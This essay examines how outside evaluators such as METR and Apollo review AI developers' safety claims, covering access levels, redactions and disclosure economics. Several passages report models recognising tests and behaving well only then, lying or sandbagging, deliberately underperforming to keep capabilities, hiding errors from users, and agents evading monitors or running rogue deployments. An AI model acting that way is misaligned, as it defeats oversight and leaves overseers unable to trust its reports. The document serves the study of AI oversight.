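METR still had two main objections, that the model might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial and that Anthropic had little convincing evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. It recommended further experiments on both points, because more correspondence could not supply the missing evidence.

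The next review, which began on 6 March, covered one section of an Anthropic risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

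METR had already found a problem with this claim by reading another Anthropic document. According to the system card for Opus 4.6, five of the 16 had first said that such a replacement was likely or already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again.

In response to questions, Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never given a direct answer, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

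METR also asked to see the survey's wording, which it criticised in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, although only the lower estimate would support a claim of very low risk. The survey's title also named the safety threshold at stake, which METR thought might push staff towards answers that ruled it out.

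Here too, some information favoured Anthropic. METR had suspected that the follow-up conversations put pressure on the five employees. The information Anthropic shared gave METR no reason to think the pressure was strong, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR completed two versions of this review on 27 April. It removed the significant issue about the miscounted answer and a minor one about wording from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct both. METR published both versions of each 2026 review and advised readers of the Opus 4.6 review to start with the earlier one (METR, 2026). Anyone who read only the corrected reports would not learn what Anthropic had first claimed or what METR's questions had changed.

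### Judging redactions

A public reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Anthropic said it removed text from its 2025 report because the text could help people misuse the models, or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit. It gave similar reasons for Opus 4.6 and made the full text available to its technical employees.

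METR read the unredacted versions and considered four questions:

1. What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
2. Did its stated reasons fit the missing text?
3. Had it struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's?
4. Did any of the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

In 2025 METR found the redactions small, correctly marked and justified. It still recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence about how much its models had changed. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of how much effective compute had grown and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. METR considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

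The Opus 4.6 report contained five redactions. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR also suggested a more accurate label for a passage that Anthropic had withheld for "public safety reasons", because the company's operational security was also at stake.

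These checks covered only text that Anthropic had cut from the report. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave in private correspondence. The section on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished surveys and internal monitoring. A reviewer can therefore find every redaction reasonable while much of the evidence remains private.

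Anthropic could also check METR's reviews before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes in 2025. In 2026, while the process was still a pilot, it had a general right to veto publication, but METR could tell the public that a review was under way. METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to protect confidential details. It wants to limit future company checks to redactions. METR accepts no payment for this work, but its *Featured Research* notes that companies provide model access and computing credits.

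Anthropic has not always had its reports reviewed in this way. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), which discusses the company's August 2026 report, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

### Reviewing an argument or building one

In these reviews, METR criticises the evidence and argument that the developer presents. METR distinguishes them from independent assessments, such as the Frontier Risk Report, in which it builds its own case for how risky or safe a system is and can consider different dangers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the two kinds of work separately.

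The difference affected the review of automated research. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields, so the survey could serve as an early warning for all of them. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument. It did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

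METR also had to look beyond Anthropic's evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. It had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also used some further information from Anthropic. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

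## When does a reviewer need its own tests or access inside the company?

When METR questioned Anthropic about training, the company could go back and check evidence it already had. It had no such evidence about how its models would behave in untried situations. An engineer can predict this behavior, but the prediction depends on the tests the reviewer already doubts, so someone has to put the model in the new situation and observe what it does.

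Questioning a company also does not settle whether it does what its documents describe. Suppose a developer writes that a monitoring program checks everything its AI agents do inside the company. The safety team may confirm this, unaware that another team has since started running agents that the program does not cover. To find the gap, a reviewer would need access to the company's systems to compare a list of all running agents with the monitor's records.

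METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried this kind of check at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or restrictions. OpenAI said it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

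### How much access testers get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper combines the first two into three access levels.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about the company's own tests | Suggested use |
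|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Brief statements, such as yes-or-no assurances | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model on their own data | Methods, sample sizes and error ranges | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also see and change the model's internal computations | Full reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or deployment decisions that depend on the results |

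Even AL1 can give testers more access than customers have. A developer may give testers a version of the model without refusal training, or switch off its filters, so that they can tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But testers who can only send prompts cannot try every input, and Charnock and colleagues note that prompting methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. At AL2, testers can train the model further, which may bring out an ability that prompting missed.

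When a gatekeeper relies on outside tests, its deployment decision depends on the results. So by these criteria, it has a case for AL3 even if the model is only slightly better than the last one.

Deeper access is also riskier for the company. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design, and access to its internal computations might help someone reconstruct parts of it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging which files they open.

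Testers often get less time than they need. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

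Better access can partly make up for having less time to test. For example, testers who can see next-word probabilities need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. But a backdoor is still very hard to find through prompts alone, even with the full training data.

These access levels describe tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. A tester with AL3 access could examine every part of a model without learning whether anyone responds to the monitor's alarms. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are broader and cover such responses, so a high access level does not imply a high assurance level.

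### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose that 5% of models like the one under review have a dangerous flaw, and that the tests raise a false alarm for 10% of sound models. These figures and the catch rates below are invented. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the flaw, and the tests pass 855 of the 950 that don't.

| Share of flawed models that the tests catch | Flawed models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model with a clean result is flawed |
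|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 45 | 900 | 5.0% |

At a catch rate of 10%, the tests raise alarms as often for sound models as for flawed ones, so a clean result gives the reviewer no evidence that the model is sound. At a catch rate of 60%, the tests would flag 30 flawed models and 95 sound ones, so a flagged model would have a 24% chance of being flawed. A gatekeeper should therefore investigate an alarm before treating it as proof of danger.

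Tests catch fewer flawed models when the models can tell they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. For example, tests might catch 90% of flawed models when the models do not recognise them as tests. If a flawed model recognises the test a third of the time and then behaves well, the catch rate falls to 60%, and the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed rises almost fourfold.

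Running more tests may not restore the lost confidence. Two tests that each catch 60% of flaws would together miss 16% if their failures were independent. But a model that recognises that one scenario is artificial will probably recognise a similar one too, so the two tests could together miss close to 40%.

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini across more than 180 test environments.

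The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this awareness from the reasoning and decreased when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. The experiment supports a causal link between test awareness and covert actions in these older models, but gives no estimate of how often they would act covertly in real use.

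A model might also hide an ability. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in a test to avoid losing capabilities, although it was deceptive less often than o3.

Timing also limits what outside tests can find. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer looking for that kind of behaviour would want training records and earlier versions of the model.

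Records of ordinary internal use are also valuable, because the model was doing real work, with fewer signs of a test. But they cover only the situations that came up, and an outsider needs the company's cooperation to read them.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR some of this internal evidence for the Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the danger of a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving.

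METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected that such deployments could become substantially more robust in the coming months, so a gatekeeper could not rely on the finding for long. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

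METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. METR regards this as an improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval.

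A company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, at any point before the company approved the use of its information. None of the four named companies withdrew, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then did. If companies with worse results were more likely to withdraw, the published findings would be too favourable.

METR says that, apart from what the report notes, redactions removed no information important to its conclusions. METR made this judgement itself and acknowledges that it was subjective. It also set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It says it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that it stands by its conclusions.

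### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, two from METR and one from Redwood, had to work through a large volume of internal material to reconstruct what many AI agents had done together. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had only two days on site, but OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

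The team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was too much to read. The researchers warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what a group of agents is doing and why.

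The weakness affects some findings more than others. A person can check a suspicious message that an AI agent points to by reading it in context, but if the agent reports that there are no others, a person would have to read the rest to be sure.

People can limit the uncertainty by checking records at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents clear 50,000 records and a researcher reads 200 of them at random without finding a problem. The share of records with problems is then unlikely to be above 1.5%, but as many as 750 records could still have them. The check would be good evidence that problems were not widespread, but it would be poor evidence that a rare event never happened.

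### Employee-like access, promised and agreed

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside evaluation. Constantin notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that the principles include time for OpenAI to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but a gatekeeper would need to hear of the problem before approving a deployment.

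On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access inside the company. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

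OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce and Goodfire are AI research labs, and Goodfire specialises in analysing models' internal workings. OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These resources vary by assessment and include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

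| Arrangement | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No prior approval; Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert controls, over four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
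| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, although METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

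METR's work at OpenAI is narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. It can set its own priorities within that run, using intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety.

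Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. However, Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

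Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A board deciding whether to release a model could therefore see results on internal-only models that the public could not. An outside regulator with only the published report would have to ask for those results.

### What employees can tell Apollo

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about interviews, which thezvi quotes in full. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

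Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring software was down for a week in March. Apollo could ask OpenAI to formally attest to the outage, or check the monitoring logs for a gap if its agreed access covers them. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can report only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and how that affects its findings.

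The rule keeps a mistaken memory or an office rumour out of a public report, and Apollo can still use a statement it can't publish to decide where to look. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo publishes evidence that may be correct but unwelcome. If only three people knew about the outage, Apollo's request for an attestation could also reveal who had talked. A gatekeeper reading Apollo's reports should therefore ask which attestations OpenAI declined.

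Employees outside the approved group cannot easily approach Apollo in confidence. If one does, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. However, METR could contact employees privately in its 2025 review of Anthropic.

### Objections, and the dismissed researchers

Many AI safety researchers said these terms fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages would show what employees told each other before anyone prepared an answer for an assessor. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine.

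OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. That is a reason to screen evaluators and control devices, but less clearly a reason to restrict which employees evaluators can interview on the premises.

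No assessor has a general mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, whereas METR appears to have such a mandate at Anthropic. thezvi considers the main omission to be that none of the four assessments checks this. That is slightly too strong, because Apollo will use training and monitoring records to examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether models attempted it during internal use.

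The announcement also came weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside team. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

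OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In a memo quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, a research executive told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators.

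In their open letter, the researchers wrote that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The public statements do not show whether the three broke the rules or whether OpenAI used the rules as an excuse.

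Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak and unsure where they stand. An assessor would have trouble detecting this caution in an interview, because an employee can answer every question truthfully and volunteer nothing.

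## What can a reader infer from what a document leaves out?

A developer can mislead a gatekeeper by leaving out an unwelcome result, even if everything it writes is true. Economists have studied the same problem in markets, where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do and may not mention the faults. Their models help a reader judge when an omission is bad news and when the developer may have had nothing to report.

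### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box contains between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may say nothing or something vague. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". In the same way, a buyer can conclude that "at least six" means exactly six. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

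In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result and suggested applying it to regulated firms and their regulators. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), every score is equally likely, and the gatekeeper knows that every developer has run the test.

1. If no developer published its score, the gatekeeper would expect 0.5 from each.
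2. Developers with scores above 0.5 would therefore publish.
3. The silent developers would now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too.
4. The average among the silent would fall to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with the worst score had no reason to publish.

A gatekeeper can work this out in advance, without any past experience of the developer. Grossman shows that the argument also holds without competition, since a monopolist faces the same suspicion. But it depends on several assumptions that may fail when reviewing an AI model.

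| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The developer cannot lie, or the gatekeeper can check its statements | The gatekeeper cannot see the training records |
| The gatekeeper knows that the developer has the evidence | The developer may never have run the test |
| Disclosure costs the developer nothing | The result may reveal trade secrets or help attackers |
| The gatekeeper can take in everything it receives | The file runs to several hundred pages |
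| The gatekeeper notices the omission and acts on it | The gatekeeper may not know that such a test exists |

The statement must also be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the claim that a box holds ten oranges with the claim that a product will make the buyer happy. In the invented safety file, the score of 12 out of 100 is like the number of oranges, while the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to the promise of happiness. A sceptical reader can press the developer to reveal the score, but can't press it to prove that the risk is acceptable.

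Long files create a different problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data, and finds that the seller reports the most favourable items. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reports only the best five, which average about 0.86. A reader who thinks these were the only tests will be far too optimistic, but one who knows there were 20 can assume that the other 15 scored no better than the worst of the five, and estimate an overall average of about 0.5. A complete list of the tests is therefore useful even if the reviewer has no time to read all the results.

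Confidentiality gives developers an innocent reason to leave information out. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith models a firm that faces a fixed cost of disclosure and discloses only if its valuation rises enough to cover that cost. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs the equivalent of 0.3 points of quality, firms with quality below 0.6 stay silent. Their average quality is 0.3, which is poor but well above the minimum of 0.

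Showing a result to a reviewer under a non-disclosure agreement should cost the developer less than publishing it. If the cost fell to 0.05, only firms below 0.1 would stay silent. A gatekeeper should therefore worry more about a result that a developer withholds even from such a reviewer than about one that it left out of the public report.

### When the developer may have no evidence

Milgrom assumed that a buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a gatekeeper often cannot tell whether a developer is hiding a result or never had one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has the information. In a simple example from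 *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a product test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one with an inconclusive result.

A short calculation shows how much protection this gives the developer. Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value is equally likely, and let p be the probability that the developer has evidence of it. Let t be the quality that the gatekeeper expects when the developer is silent. A developer with evidence publishes if its quality is above t and stays silent if it is below. Silence can then arise in two ways:

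- The developer has no evidence. This has probability 1 − p, and average quality is 1/2.
- The developer has evidence of quality below t. This has probability pt, and average quality is t/2.

The gatekeeper's expectation is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. For the gatekeeper to be right on average, it must equal t:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

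t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability that evidence exists (p) | Expected quality after silence (t) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

If evidence exists only half the time, silence lowers the gatekeeper's estimate modestly, from 0.5 to 0.41. If evidence almost certainly exists, silence lowers the estimate nearly to the value of the worst possible result. A gatekeeper who kept the estimate at 0.5 despite silence would overrate silent developers. If evidence existed 90% of the time, for example, developers could hide every result below 0.5, and the silent ones would average about 0.30.

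The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did not know whether DeepMind had unpublished hazard analyses, so they could infer little from the lack of published ones about what such analyses would have shown.

A gatekeeper can make omissions more informative by raising p, the probability that a developer has evidence. If a rule requires every developer to run a certain test, a developer that leaves out the result can no longer plausibly suggest that it has none. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the share of developers with evidence that withhold it falls from 41% to 9%. The rule also stops developers from avoiding bad news by not running the test. The calculation ignores that choice because it treats p as fixed.

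Direct questions work in a similar way. A reviewer can ask whether the developer ran a test, when, and with what result. METR's assurance checklist for Anthropic included a question of this kind about monitoring.

The company's later behaviour may also reveal what it knew. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information that is less bad than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if an outside tester reports a dangerous ability and the developer replies with milder internal results from months earlier, a gatekeeper should ask why those results were missing from the file.

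Company managers issue bad-news forecasts more often than these standard models can explain, according to research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. If some AI developers publish whatever they find, a silent developer is more likely to have no evidence, so a gatekeeper should suspect it somewhat less than the table implies.

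The option to hide bad results can also affect which risks a company takes. In an example from *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), a manager chooses between a project certain to be worth 4 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, for an average of 3. If observers expect the safe project, they will value the manager's project at 4 when nothing is published, so the manager can gamble, publish a 6 and hide a 0. If the manager has evidence of the result half the time, gambling produces an average valuation of 4.5. Observers eventually come to expect the gamble and value the manager's projects at 3 on average, so the manager ends up worse off than if hiding had been impossible.

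### When the developer can lie

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer can omit facts but not invent them. A direct question makes omission harder, but the developer can still falsely deny having run a test. If the reviewer cannot check the reply, its value as evidence depends on what the developer stands to lose by lying.

A penalty will deter a company that cares only about money from lying if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from the lie. Suppose a false statement earns a company an extra $50 million by letting it launch a model on time. A $500 million penalty deters the lie if the chance of detection is at least 10%. A $1 million penalty can never deter it, because the company would keep $49 million even if it were certain to be caught.

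The condition changes if the company also loses the gain when caught, for example because the gatekeeper withdraws approval before the company has earned the money from the model.

| Penalty | Detection chance needed if the company keeps the $50 million | Detection chance needed if it loses the $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | 9% |
| $50 million | 100% | 50% |
| $1 million | Impossible | 98% |

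Taking away the gain makes a moderate penalty much more effective, but a small penalty still deters only if detection is nearly certain. A fine that a statute caps at a fixed sum also deters less as launches become more valuable.

The reviewer can raise the chance of detecting a false statement by checking statements against logs or interviewing staff. If it checks one in ten statements at random and recognises every false one it checks, it reaches the 10% chance of detection required for the $500 million penalty to work. A false claim that no record could contradict would almost certainly go undetected, so even a very large penalty may not make such claims reliable. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's wrong checklist answer about training, except by encouraging companies to check before they answer.

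A guarantee can sometimes replace a statement that nobody can check. Grossman considers a seller who cannot prove a product's quality but can promise compensation if it breaks. A full guarantee leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the product works. A seller of good products could offer one cheaply, so offering less suggests that the seller expects failures.

An AI developer could promise compensation for a defined kind of incident, and a gatekeeper could learn something from a refusal. But the argument depends on the buyer being unable to cause the breakdown, and users can misuse a model. A developer may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and many of the victims would not be its customers.

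### What an opponent adds

A gatekeeper can also invite someone with opposed interests to contest the developer's case. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when such competition brings out all the relevant facts, assuming that the parties can provide verifiable information. A decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because scepticism alone can lead the parties to disclose what they know. For a less expert decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for missing knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An inexperienced regulator therefore has more to gain than an expert one from inviting an opponent.

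An opponent also has a reason to look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one investigator who must search for evidence on both sides with two advocates who each search on one side. It assumes that pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard someone looked. An investigator who has found evidence for one side gains little from finding evidence for the other, because the two may cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. Each advocate's pay depends on winning, so each has a reason to keep searching.

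This suggests that a gatekeeper should hire a critic separately from the neutral evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter bans pay that depends on results, which would remove the critic's incentive to search.

Extending the earlier calculation shows how the benefit depends on access to evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues add to Dye's model a challenger who has evidence with its own probability and reveals bad results. Suppose the developer has evidence 90% of the time and the challenger's access is independent of the developer's.

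| Probability that the challenger has evidence | Expected quality if both are silent | Share of all cases in which the developer successfully hides a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 5% |

A well-informed challenger would probably reveal a bad result that the developer left out, so a reader has less reason to be suspicious when neither mentions one. But AI developers often control what outsiders can see, so a challenger may have the least access when the developer has the most to hide.

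The middle row also illustrates the burden of proof. If neither side produces evidence, the gatekeeper's estimate falls below 0.5 because the developer was more likely to have had some. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) found that an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties does better than one who investigates alone, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Shin attributes this to the fact that an arbitrator who hears both parties can allocate the burden of proof effectively.

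This advantage depends on the parties being informed. According to Shin's 1997 working paper, each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, so giving a critic only a little access may not help much.

Other models give less support for relying on opposing parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that each party presents its most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator uses the average of a sample. It finds that neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more but the investigator is unbiased. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that if disclosure is costly, adding another informed party can even leave the decision-maker worse off, because each party may reveal less when it expects the other to reveal more.

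An opponent with no access to the facts, as in the top row of the table, changes neither the gatekeeper's estimate nor the share of hidden results. A rival company may have strong reasons to dispute a claim about how a developer trained its model, but without training records or a witness it can only call the claim unproven. That may help a gatekeeper who would otherwise have trusted the claim, but not one who was already sceptical.

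## Does oral questioning find errors that reading misses?

Researchers have tested whether seeing and questioning people improves judgement, mostly with mock suspects, mock jurors and tribunal panels. It can help a great deal when the questions bring out facts missing from the written file, but it helps little when questioners rely on a person's manner.

### Judging honesty from manner

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research on 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

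According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the same two researchers later found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individuals scored about 75%, no higher than the best score expected from guessing in such a large group.

These experiments typically used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of that design. In a safety review, most answers are probably true. Suppose engineers give 1,000 answers, 100 of them lies. A reviewer with average skill would suspect 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 truths. Only 12% of the suspected answers would be lies, compared with 10% of all the answers.

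A person's manner is even less useful for finding honest mistakes, because someone who is sincerely wrong isn't hiding anything. Anthropic's staff appear to have believed their first answer to METR about training pressure, so a reviewer watching them give it would probably have seen no sign that it was wrong.

### Questions that draw out checkable answers

Results were much better when experts could ask the questions themselves. Medical Xpress (2014) reports on experiments in which some participants had cheated. One trained interrogator questioned 33 of them and classified every one correctly. Five US federal agents used a freer style in interviews of 3 to 17 minutes and were right in 87 of 89 cases.

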